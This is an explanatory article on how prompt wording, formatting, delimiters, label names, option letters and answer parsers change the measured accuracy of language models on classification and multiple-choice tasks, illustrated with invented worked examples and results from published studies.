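# How prompt templates and answer parsing change the measured accuracy of language models on classification tasks

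## How does a model's text become an accuracy score?

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or world, sports, business or science for a news article. Researchers use such tasks to measure language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because every test item has a known correct category and the results can be summarized in a single figure, usually the share of items the model got right. Older classifiers output only a category, but a language model produces text, which may be the single word "Positive", a paragraph of commentary, or a remark that fits no category. The evaluator therefore has to decide how to word the question, what to call the categories and how to read the reply, and any of these decisions can change the score even when the model stays the same.

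A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate an answer, the software appends the most probable token (or draws one with some randomness), runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until it reaches a stopping token or a length limit. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a Hugging Face guide, describes this loop in more detail.

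A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and suitable responses, so it tends to answer the question. A short prompt alone often leaves the task ambiguous for a base model, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) points out, so evaluators usually put a few demonstrations, meaning solved examples of the task, before the test item. After five reviews that each end in "Sentiment: positive" or "Sentiment: negative", the model will most likely complete a sixth with one of the same two words.

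### One review, step by step

The following example is invented, including the model, its outputs and all the figures. The test item is a one-line film review: "I expected to hate this film, and I was wrong." The model has to classify it as positive or negative, and these two categories are called the label set. A human annotator has labelled the review positive, which the evaluation treats as the correct answer.

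The evaluator inserts the review into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for the item:

"Review: {review} Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word."

Only the part in braces changes from one item to the next. The label words here are "positive" and "negative", but the evaluator could have chosen "good" and "bad", or the letters A and B. Templates in actual use differ in much more than their label words. The film-review templates in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) include both sentence openings for the model to continue, such as "All in all, the film was", and full instructions that list the two permitted labels.

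The model's output is "Positive." This is a string of nine characters, and its capital letter and full stop keep it from matching the label positive. A parser therefore converts the output to a label. In this example, it strips punctuation and surrounding spaces, changes capitals to lower case, and checks whether the result is identical to one of the label words. It is, so the parser returns positive. The scoring program compares that with the annotator's label and records a 1 if they agree, as they do here, or a 0 if they do not. It does the same for every review in the test and averages the results to get the accuracy score.

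Standard software follows the same order. LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing library, passes data through a task definition (which holds the template), the model, a stage of "filters" where parsing happens, and a scorer, according to its documentation, *Concepts & Architecture*. The filter stage is optional. Without it, the scorer compares the model's raw text with the correct answer.

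A parser is a function that takes any text, including an empty string or a refusal, and returns either one label from the label set or the value "no label". Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write it as φ: V* → Y ∪ {⊥}, where V* is the set of all finite token sequences, Y is the label set and ⊥ stands for no label. By this definition, a parser always returns the same result for the same text, but a human reader might disagree with that result.

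With that notation the whole procedure fits on one line. Let T be the template, M the model, and xᵢ and yᵢ the i-th test item and its correct label, with n items in all. Then

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[ φ(M(T(xᵢ))) = yᵢ ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it does not. The model appears in this formula between the template and the parser, and a change in any of the three can change the result. People nevertheless speak of "the model's accuracy", as if the other two were neutral. They can matter a good deal: in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a more permissive parser raised accuracy from 85.68% to 90.17% on outputs the model had already written. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who develop the LM Evaluation Harness, draw the practical consequence. Without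 the extraction code or the raw outputs, an outsider can hardly tell whether a model got the answers wrong or got the format wrong.

### Two routes to a label

The example so far uses generation scoring, in which the model writes an answer and a parser reads a label from it. Biderman and colleagues consider this the closer match to ordinary use, since chatbot users see the model's text but not its probabilities. However, the score depends on the parser, and a parser that suits one model's phrasing may not suit another's. Even short answers can be misread. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested eleven models on datasets that included film reviews with five grades of sentiment. Its parser for plain-text answers looks for the longest label first, because a search that began with "positive" would find it inside "very positive" and return the wrong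 grade.

Token-probability scoring does without a written answer. The evaluator gives the model a prompt that ends in, say, "Sentiment:" and looks up the probability of each label word as the continuation. Suppose that for the invented review the model assigns 0.46 to "positive" and 0.31 to "negative", with the remaining 0.23 scattered over the rest of the vocabulary. The program picks positive. Where a label word takes up several tokens, the program multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. In practice it adds their logarithms:

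log P(label | prompt) = Σ log p(tokenⱼ | prompt, token₁ … tokenⱼ₋₁)

When a label is scored by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, each extra token normally lowers the sum. This puts long labels at a disadvantage, so many evaluators divide the sum by the label's length. The probabilities can also serve as a measure of confidence, and calibration is how well that confidence matches the rate of correct answers.

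Parsing can't fail with this method because the program compares only the labels in the set. The Hugging Face guide warns that the same restriction can inflate a model's measured accuracy. If the two probabilities had been 0.02 and 0.01, the program would still have picked positive and recorded a correct answer, although the model would almost certainly have produced something else if left to write freely.

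The scoring method depends largely on the kind of model. Token-probability scoring is more common during pretraining, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because models at that stage do not yet answer in a question-and-answer format. For models with later training, the standard method is to compare the written answer with the correct one. The choice also depends on access, since many companies that offer their models only over the internet do not release token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the newest closed models are more restrictive than their predecessors. Some studies use both methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice mathematics test, ranks answer options by probability for models with downloadable weights and uses generated text for closed ones.

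Scores based on first-token probabilities are not interchangeable with scores based on written answers, so comparing them needs caution. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the full written answer on multiple-choice questions, and found that the first token was often a poor match for the written answer in instruction-tuned models of the time. A model might give one option letter the highest probability, then choose another option or decline to answer in its written response.

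### Accuracy, macro F1 and parse failure rate

In an invented example, a model classifies ten reviews, seven positive and three negative, by generating text. Six of the positive reviews are labeled positive, and the output for the seventh is unparsed, meaning the parser returns no label for it. One of the negative reviews is labeled negative and the other two are labeled positive.

Accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the number of items, which here is (6 + 1) / 10 = 0.70. This counts the unparsed output as an error, as Cook and Song do.

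The parse failure rate is the share of outputs that are unparsed, here 1 / 10 = 0.10. It can differ sharply between models given the same prompt. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a study of anxiety detection in social media posts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave no usable label for 15.1% of the full-text posts, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave a valid label for all of them. The study recommends reporting the rate with accuracy, since accuracy alone does not distinguish a wrong label from a missing one.

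Accuracy has another weakness, which has nothing to do with parsing. A program that answered "positive" to all ten reviews would also score 0.70, without reading any of them. Macro-averaged F1, or macro F1, exposes this by grading each category separately. For a given category, precision is the share of items with that predicted label that truly belong to it, and recall is the share of items truly in the category that received the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low. scikit-learn's *f1_score*, the function most Python users would reach for, computes it as

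F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the items correctly given the label, FP the items wrongly given it, and FN the items that should have had it and did not.

For the positive category in the example, TP is 6, FP is 2 and FN is 1 (the unparsed review), so F1 is 12/15 = 0.80. For the negative category, TP is 1, FP is 0 and FN is 2, so F1 is 2/4 = 0.50. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, 0.65. The program that always answers "positive" has an F1 of 0.82 on the positive category and 0 on the negative one, so its macro F1 is 0.41.

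Macro F1 also depends on the implementation. By default, scikit-learn averages F1 over every label that occurs in the correct answers or the predictions. If the evaluator's code records unparsed outputs as "Unknown", scikit-learn counts "Unknown" as a third category with an F1 of 0, and the macro F1 of the same ten predictions falls from 0.65 to 0.43. Some papers use "macro F1" for a different calculation, which averages precision and recall over the categories and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. That version gives 0.71 on these ten reviews.

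### One model, two templates, two parsers

We can now repeat the procedure for the review "I expected to hate this film, and I was wrong", using the same model with a second template and a second parser.

The new template reads: "Review: {review} Explain briefly what the reviewer thought of the film, then finish with 'Answer:' and either positive or negative." The model responds, "The reviewer had low hopes but enjoyed the film. Answer: positive". The new parser searches the output for "Answer:" followed by a label word and returns that word. If it finds no match, it returns no label. The original parser still requires the whole output to equal a label word.

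| Template and output | Whole-output parser | "Answer:" parser |
|---|---|---|
| One-word template: "Positive." | positive, marked right | no label, marked wrong |
| Explain-first template: "The reviewer had low hopes but enjoyed the film. Answer: positive" | no label, marked wrong | positive, marked right |

A human reader would count both outputs as correct. Each parser works with its intended template and fails with the other, so it makes little sense to judge a template or a parser on its own.

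Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, has scorers similar to both parsers. Its documentation page *Scorers* lists exact(), which requires the whole output to match, and answer(), for prompts that tell the model to end with "ANSWER:" and its choice. When answer() cannot find the pattern, Inspect marks the item incorrect and logs the reason as an invalid response format. When the output contains the correct label inside a longer sentence, exact() also marks the item incorrect but logs no such reason, so the log entry looks the same as for a wrong label.

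A looser scorer, Inspect's includes(), checks only whether the correct label word appears anywhere in the output. It would mark both outputs in the table correct, as well as the output "Positive or negative? Hard to say."

Suppose the invented model picks the correct label for 90 of 100 reviews and always phrases its answers as in the table. Its measured accuracy is 0.90 if the template and parser match and 0 if they don't. A score of 0 would lead an evaluator to check the raw outputs, but a partial mismatch is harder to notice. If the model uses the expected format for only 80 of the reviews, and picks the correct label 90% of the time in both groups, its measured accuracy is 0.72, which looks like the score of a somewhat weaker model.

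## How much do the wording and layout of the prompt change the score?

Changing the template can move a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point or by more than seventy, depending on the model, the task and the change made. In an early systematic study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared templates that differ only in punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They measured the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that one model gets on the same items under different templates.

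### FormatSpread

FormatSpread, the paper's tool, generates variants of a task's original template. It treats a template as a row of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a placeholder for the text. It can change the separator, the capitalization of the descriptor, the spacing or punctuation between fields, and the numbering of answer options (A, B, C may become 1, 2, 3 or I, II, III). It doesn't change the descriptors' wording, so all the variants mean the same thing. A few other rules exclude layouts that people are unlikely to write.

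Running 320 variants on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model calls for a single task. FormatSpread uses far fewer by concentrating on the best and worst variants, which it finds with a method called Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each variant's accuracy. In every round, it draws a random value from each distribution, runs the variant with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that variant's distribution with the results. Good variants get most of the calls, but a variant with few tests can still be picked because its distribution is still wide. After half the calls, FormatSpread switches to picking the lowest draw to find the worst variant. With 51,200 calls, it came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the calls were divided equally among the variants.

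Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks, 34 of them classification and 19 multiple choice, and kept the demonstrations the same throughout. Later papers often quote their figure of 76 points, which is the spread of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on its most sensitive task. For GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, the median spread over the 53 tasks was 6.4 points, even with 320 templates per task. The paper gives fuller figures for two models, both with 320 templates:

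| Spread over 53 tasks, in points | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.4 | 17.1 |
| Mean | 11.0 | 22.1 |
| Most sensitive quarter of tasks | 14.8 or more | 29.2 or more |
| Maximum | 56.2 | 87.6 |

The maximum describes one task out of 53. It is a useful warning because an evaluator can't know in advance whether a new task will behave like that one. The median is a better guide to what usually happens. On half of the tasks, GPT-3.5's scores with its best and worst templates differed by 6.4 points or less. Two ordinary templates would typically differ by less, because the spread compares the extremes. The spread also tends to grow with the number of templates. Going from 10 templates to 20 would add at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, by the paper's estimate, so spreads from studies with different numbers of templates are not directly comparable.

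The two models in the table were also scored differently. Llama 2 70B's figures come from token probabilities. OpenAI did not release full probabilities for GPT-3.5, so its written answers counted as correct only if they began with the correct label. This probably increased GPT-3.5's spread. In the open models, written answers gave larger spreads than token probabilities did, with medians between 12 and 28 points, partly because some templates led to outputs that matched no valid option.

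Some of the largest differences came from very small edits. One task asks the model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Scored by token probabilities, Llama 2 7B got 4.3% with "passage:" and "answer:" as descriptors and 82.6% without the two colons. In the paper's results for written answers, the version with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%. Such cases are not typical. Across all 53 tasks, 11% of single edits changed accuracy by 5 points or more under token-probability scoring, and 24% did so with written answers.

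The effect of changing a template seems hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues looked at pairs of successive edits and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as expected by chance, so an evaluator cannot expect to reach a good template by improving it one step at a time. Good templates also don't carry over reliably from one model to another. When one format did worse than another with Llama 2 7B, it also did worse with Llama 2 13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

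### Plain text, Markdown and JSON

A bigger change is to move the whole prompt into another layout. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared plain text, Markdown (a light markup for headings and lists), and two formats for structured data, YAML and JSON, while keeping the instructions, examples and question the same. It tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4.

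On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on academic subjects, the basic GPT-3.5 version scored 59.7% with JSON prompts and 50.0% with Markdown prompts. Both GPT-4 versions scored higher with Markdown. The 1106-preview version scored 81.2% with Markdown and 73.9% with JSON, and the other version had a smaller gap. The measured difference between the basic GPT-3.5 version and GPT-4 1106-preview was therefore about 14 points with JSON and 31 points with Markdown.

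He and colleagues also counted how often a model responded identically under two layouts. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, Markdown and JSON produced the same response on only 16% of questions. That is suspiciously low, because a model that gets 50% right with one layout and 60% with the other should get about 30% of questions right with both, even if its errors under the two layouts are unrelated. He and colleagues probably counted responses as different even when only the phrasing changed and the chosen option did not.

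The best prompt format can still differ between newer models. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested four formats on 50 calculations about electricity networks, a numerical task rather than a classification task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had its highest average error with the format that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its lowest.

### One character between demonstrations

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the delimiter, the character that separates one demonstration from the next, and kept the question, the demonstrations and their order fixed. They tried 30 delimiters, including the comma, hash sign, question mark and line break. The main tests used instruction-tuned open models and three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

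On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B's scores differed by 23.5 points between the best and worst delimiters, according to the paper's summary. This is the source of the "23%" in the abstract, but the detailed results include a lower score, for the dollar sign, which would make the spread 25 points. The spread was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. On ARC-Challenge, the same delimiters changed scores far less, with spreads of 1.8 to 10.5 points across the four open models.

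A question mark is an odd way to separate examples, and without a line break the answer to one example runs straight into the next question. Some of the loss may therefore come from prompts that are hard to follow. But the line break, the most ordinary separator, did not always give the best score. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 52.5% on MMLU with a line break and 65.0% with an exclamation mark.

The effect also appeared in a task closer to everyday classification. In Banking77, a model sorts bank customers' messages by intent. Su and colleagues replaced the category names with codes such as "class_00", so the model could learn the categories only from the examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated those examples.

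Using a larger model did not consistently reduce the spread. With Llama 3.1 70B instead of Llama 3.1 8B, the spread was slightly smaller on MMLU (16.1 points, down from 18.3) and ARC-Challenge (2.6, down from 5.8), but larger on CommonsenseQA (40.0, up from 29.1). The larger model was more accurate on average on all three benchmarks.

GPT-4o had the largest spread in the paper, 45.6 points on MMLU. It scored 33.0% with a question mark, 48.9% with a colon, 61.0% with an exclamation mark, and between 65.1% and 78.6% with the other 27 delimiters. Unlike the open models, GPT-4o had to write its answers, and the researchers built their own parser after the standard one failed to read them. The results do not separate wrong answers from unparsed ones, so the lowest scores may partly reflect parsing failures.

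As a remedy, Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that named the delimiter, such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by X". Average accuracy rose for all three models they tried, on all three benchmarks. The gain was as small as 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B on ARC-Challenge and as large as 27.9 for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA. The paper presents this as an improvement in robustness. The spread, however, which can be worked out from the full results, did not always shrink:

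| Spread without → with the delimiter named | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 → 17.5 | 5.8 → 6.4 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5 → 15.7 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 → 16.5 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

When the prompt named the delimiter, the delimiter's effect on the score shrank in five of the nine cases and grew in the other four. Naming the delimiter takes little effort and seems to help models on average, but the choice of delimiter can still affect the score.

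The researchers also tried to remove the sensitivity by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on general instruction data, once with the usual line breaks and once with random delimiters in their place. The random delimiters brought no consistent improvement. After fine-tuning with the usual line breaks, the model's MMLU scores with all 30 delimiters already lay within 1.2 points of each other. Without scores from before the fine-tuning, it is hard to say whether the training made the model this stable or it already was. Either way, even a small model does not always show large delimiter effects.

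Su and colleagues investigated why the delimiter matters so much by using a simpler task, in which the model finds a given key in a list and returns the value next to it. Llama 3.1 8B scored from 0% to 95%, depending on the delimiter. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. The correct key had 25% more influence with line breaks than with spaces, which suggests that a good delimiter helps the model pick out the relevant example.

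### Prompts that never state the task

Many studies of prompt sensitivity use very short templates. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* argues that much of the instability in these studies arises because the prompt doesn't tell the model what to do. For news classification, one of its minimal prompts is the article followed by "This topic is about", while the instruction prompts ask for the topic and list the options. For multiple-choice questions, even the minimal prompts include the options, but they don't tell the model to reply with a letter.

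The researchers wrote or collected ten prompts of each kind for every dataset. They tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The text classification datasets were SST2 (film reviews), AG News (news topics) and ISEAR (seven emotions). The multiple-choice tests were MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the easy and challenging parts of ARC. They scored every model both by token probabilities and by generation, where a parser searched the output for a label and returned none unless it found exactly one.

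On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by about 2 to 3 points on average across instruction prompts and by 20 to 30 points across minimal ones. These figures may not be directly comparable with the spreads above, because the study mostly reports standard deviations. Average accuracy was only about 3 points higher with instructions. Their main benefit here was that accuracy depended much less on which of the ten prompts the evaluator chose.

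The results for text classification were less consistent. Under token-probability scoring, instruction prompts did worse than minimal ones on AG News for all models. They also did worse on all three text datasets for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B, mostly in the base versions, and their scores sometimes varied more. The study suggests, without testing either explanation, that small or old models may struggle with longer instructions and that the AG News result may reflect something peculiar to the dataset, such as its presence in the training data.

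Instructions had a clearer advantage with generation scoring, where minimal prompts often failed to beat random guessing. This is partly a result of how answers are parsed. A model can reasonably continue "All in all, the film was" with "a delight", but the parser will find neither "positive" nor "negative" in that answer.

Giving two demonstrations per category was the most consistent remedy, especially in instruction-tuned models. It raised accuracy and reduced variation for both kinds of prompt. Calibration, which corrects a model's bias toward certain labels, helped almost as much, but adding it to demonstrations gave little further improvement. Another published method, which appends a string of "unknown" tokens to the prompt, often lowered accuracy. Applying the chat format designed for instruction-tuned models improved scores for written answers but lowered scores based on token probabilities.

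The label probabilities help explain the instability of minimal prompts. After such a prompt, the labels typically had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, which the study describes as more or less random. Prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities tended to score better. The correlation was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.34 for Llama 2 13B, which sometimes did well even with low probabilities.

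The researchers then trained classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct label from the models' internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They trained a separate probe for every layer and prompt. If a probe succeeds, the model contains the information needed for the answer, even if its written answer is wrong.

On SST2 and AG News, the probes did about equally well with both kinds of prompt. On ISEAR, the harder emotion task, they did somewhat better with instructions. On multiple-choice questions, they were about 10 points less accurate with minimal prompts, and their accuracy varied more from prompt to prompt. A vague prompt therefore seems to affect mainly the model's output on simple classification, but also its internal processing on harder questions. However, the probes were trained on labeled data and could find non-linear patterns, so their success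 does not prove that the model itself uses the same information. Linear probes fell below chance in the later layers.

### Methods for reducing the spread

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several published remedies under the same conditions. It used 52 tasks chosen by FormatSpread's criteria, ten formats per task, and eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two demonstrations.

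Batch calibration, which subtracts each label's average score over a batch of items, did best. It significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all eight, with almost no extra computation. But it pushes predictions toward equal use of the labels, and its performance fell more than any other method's when the researchers resampled each task so that one category made up 90% of the items. Many real classification tasks, such as detecting harassment, also have one very common category.

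Template ensembles run every item through several templates and average the label probabilities. They reduced the spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, apparently because a single bad template could distort the average. Fine-tuning on examples in varied formats raised accuracy considerably, but reduced the spread in only one model and increased it in another.

In all eight models, accuracy also varied more across formats when the model wrote its answer than when the evaluator compared probabilities. The standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 5.5 and 3.

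Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models on ten of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Higher accuracy alone does not explain the difference, since GPT-4.1 scored only about 2 points above Qwen 2.5 7B on these tasks. The large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Taking a majority vote over the answers from several templates, which needs no access to probabilities, cut the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

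### Tests on more recent models

Studies from 2026 had mixed results. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions: no special prompt, an expert persona, and a constrained format. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between conditions. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%, and GPT-5 was similarly stable, with all differences shown to be within 2 points. At 98% accuracy, however, few questions are left on which a prompt could make a difference. The small models' results varied too much to establish that the conditions were equivalent.

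Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made more kinds of change and found larger effects. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning), Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, without demonstrations. The changes included typos and merged words, extra characters before and after the prompt (padding), added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. For each group of changes, the table shows the drop from the clean prompt to the worst variant, averaged over the six benchmarks:

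| Drop in points | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues argue that sensitivity doesn't disappear with scale, and conclude that leading commercial models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones. Their figures for typos support this, but typos damage the question itself, so those figures are weak evidence about the choice of template. Padding is closer to the edits in FormatSpread, and it lowered the commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and those of all six open models by more than 5. Larger or newer models seem to be less sensitive to pure layout changes, but not to every harmless change, since GPT-5 lost points when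 prompts were paraphrased.

Changing the prompt can still drastically change a recent model's score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used the standard prompts of LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, which include demonstrations. On five classification tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 36.4% and 66.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded 87% on each. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a simpler prompt without demonstrations on one of these tasks, it answered 143 of 154 items correctly (92.9%). They attribute its low score on that task to the prompt format rather than to a limit of the model.

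### Changes that the average hides

The template can change individual answers even when the spread in accuracy is small. Suppose a model answers four items with templates A and B. It gets the first item right with both templates, the second wrong with both, the third right only with A, and the fourth right only with B. Both templates score 50%, so the spread is zero, although two of the four answers are right with one template and wrong with the other.

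Romanou and colleagues measure this by splitting the variance of the results into two parts. If pᵢ is the share of prompt variants under which the model gets item i right, then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of pᵢ is large when some items are consistently easy and others consistently hard, while the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is large when the model gets the same items right only some of the time. In the four-item example each part is 0.125, so the prompt accounts for half of the variance. In the experiments, the prompt's share also reached about half for the most affected models. That share is an upper limit because each prompt was run only once, and a model that generates text with some randomness may change its answer to the same prompt.

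Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), examined the same problem in four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, so a template helped with some items and hurt with others. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every item. Sadrieh also developed two training methods that reconcile the conflicting updates a model receives from different phrasings of the same example. They nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods, including training on several phrasings, raised accuracy without reliably making the answers more stable.

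## Why do label names, option letters and token probabilities matter?

An evaluator who has settled on a layout still has to decide what to call the categories. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, tested how much these names matter on six sets of English social media posts. They gave GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-OA, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's 30-billion-parameter Llama model, prompts without demonstrations, then replaced the label words with synonyms. For the hate speech dataset, they started with "offensive" and "non-offensive" and tried four alternatives:

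| Category name | GPT-3.5 accuracy (macro F1), % | LLaMA-OA accuracy (macro F1), % |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 70.4 (69.1) | 69.8 (68.2) |
| Hateful | 73.9 (71.2) | 75.6 (72.5) |
| Abusive | 72.2 (69.3) | 64.8 (64.2) |
| Toxic | 64.1 (63.5) | 70.7 (67.8) |
| Derogatory | 68.2 (66.8) | 58.1 (58.1) |

The choice of label name changed accuracy by about 10 points for GPT-3.5 and 17 for LLaMA-OA. Many of the errors depended on the name. With "hateful", its best name, GPT-3.5 misclassified about 880 of the 3,380 test posts, but it classified roughly two-thirds of those correctly under at least one other name. It misclassified the other 302 under all five names.

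Accuracy can exaggerate the benefit of renaming a label. On the sarcasm dataset, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 62.9% with "sarcasm" to 77.8% with "disingenuous", but its macro F1 rose only from 59.7% to 61.9%. About 78% of the posts are not sarcastic, so the new word probably just led the model to choose the sarcastic category less often.

In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) found larger effects in stance classification, where the model decides whether a text supports or opposes a claim. They collected synonyms such as "agree", "endorse" and "pro" from a lexical database and a chatbot, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and tested the resulting label sets on nine datasets with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The best and worst label sets differed by more than 0.1 in macro F1 for every model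 on every dataset. On one dataset with two categories, Llama 3.1 8B scored from 0.300 to 0.898, though the 0.300 was an exception, since the average was 0.805 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. It scored 0.759 with the dataset's own labels, "pro" and "con".

Parsing explains little of this, since the models gave a permitted word in more than 95% of cases. Changing the order of the label words had little effect on average, but it could lower the score of a good label set by more than 0.2. Longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", made little difference on average, though a few scores rose or fell by about 0.2.

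Li and colleagues also built a method for choosing label words that needs only 100 unlabeled items. It relies on their finding that better label sets tended to produce fewer extreme activations inside the model. The strength of this link varied, with a correlation between extreme activations and performance of −0.60 for Flan-T5 on one stance dataset but close to zero for Llama 3.1 on AG News.

### Meaning or preference?

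A synonym can change the score partly because it may shift the meaning of the category, so that the model applies a slightly different criterion. "Hateful" improved both models' results in the table, perhaps because it describes the dataset's subject, racism and sexism, better than "offensive" does.

A model may also favor a word regardless of its meaning. The word "toxic" lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy and slightly raised LLaMA-OA's, while "abusive" did the opposite. Meaning alone does not easily explain this, although the two models may have learned somewhat different senses of the same word. Li and colleagues saw clearer signs of preference in Flan-T5, which tended to answer "support" every time when offered "support", "deny" and "neither" on one dataset.

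*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) linked such preferences to how common a word is. On a dataset with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between how often a label word appears on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

If a model has a fixed preference for one label, that label gets about the same advantage on every item, so an evaluator can estimate the advantage and remove it. If the label's wording has changed the criterion the model applies, the model will rank the items differently, and the evaluator needs a better word.

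### Option letters and their order

Multiple-choice prompts replace label words with letters. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example of a question about the color of corn, with yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. The evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. To answer correctly, the model has to identify yellow as the color of corn and match it to option A.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called the second step symbol binding and showed that some models were bad at it. GPT-3 chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and still chose A when French beans came first and pizza last. They then put 100 science questions to several models in all 24 possible orders of the four options, and measured how often each model chose its own most frequent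 answer, whatever letter that answer had. A model that always responds "A" would score 25% on this measure. GPT-2 came close to that, and GPT-3 did about half as well as the best models, Codex and the larger InstructGPT.

Symbol binding also determines which scoring method suits a model. The alternative to letters was to leave the options out of the prompt and compare the probabilities of their full texts. On the full set of science questions, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the best version of that method and 41.4% with letters, while Codex scored 65.6% with full texts and 83.0% with letters. The gap between the two models was therefore 8 points with full texts and 42 with letters. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), language models seem to settle on an option first and connect it with its letter shortly before they respond.

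A model that can bind letters may still favor some of them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models by moving every correct answer to the same letter. These are some of the results on MMLU, in percent:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
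| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

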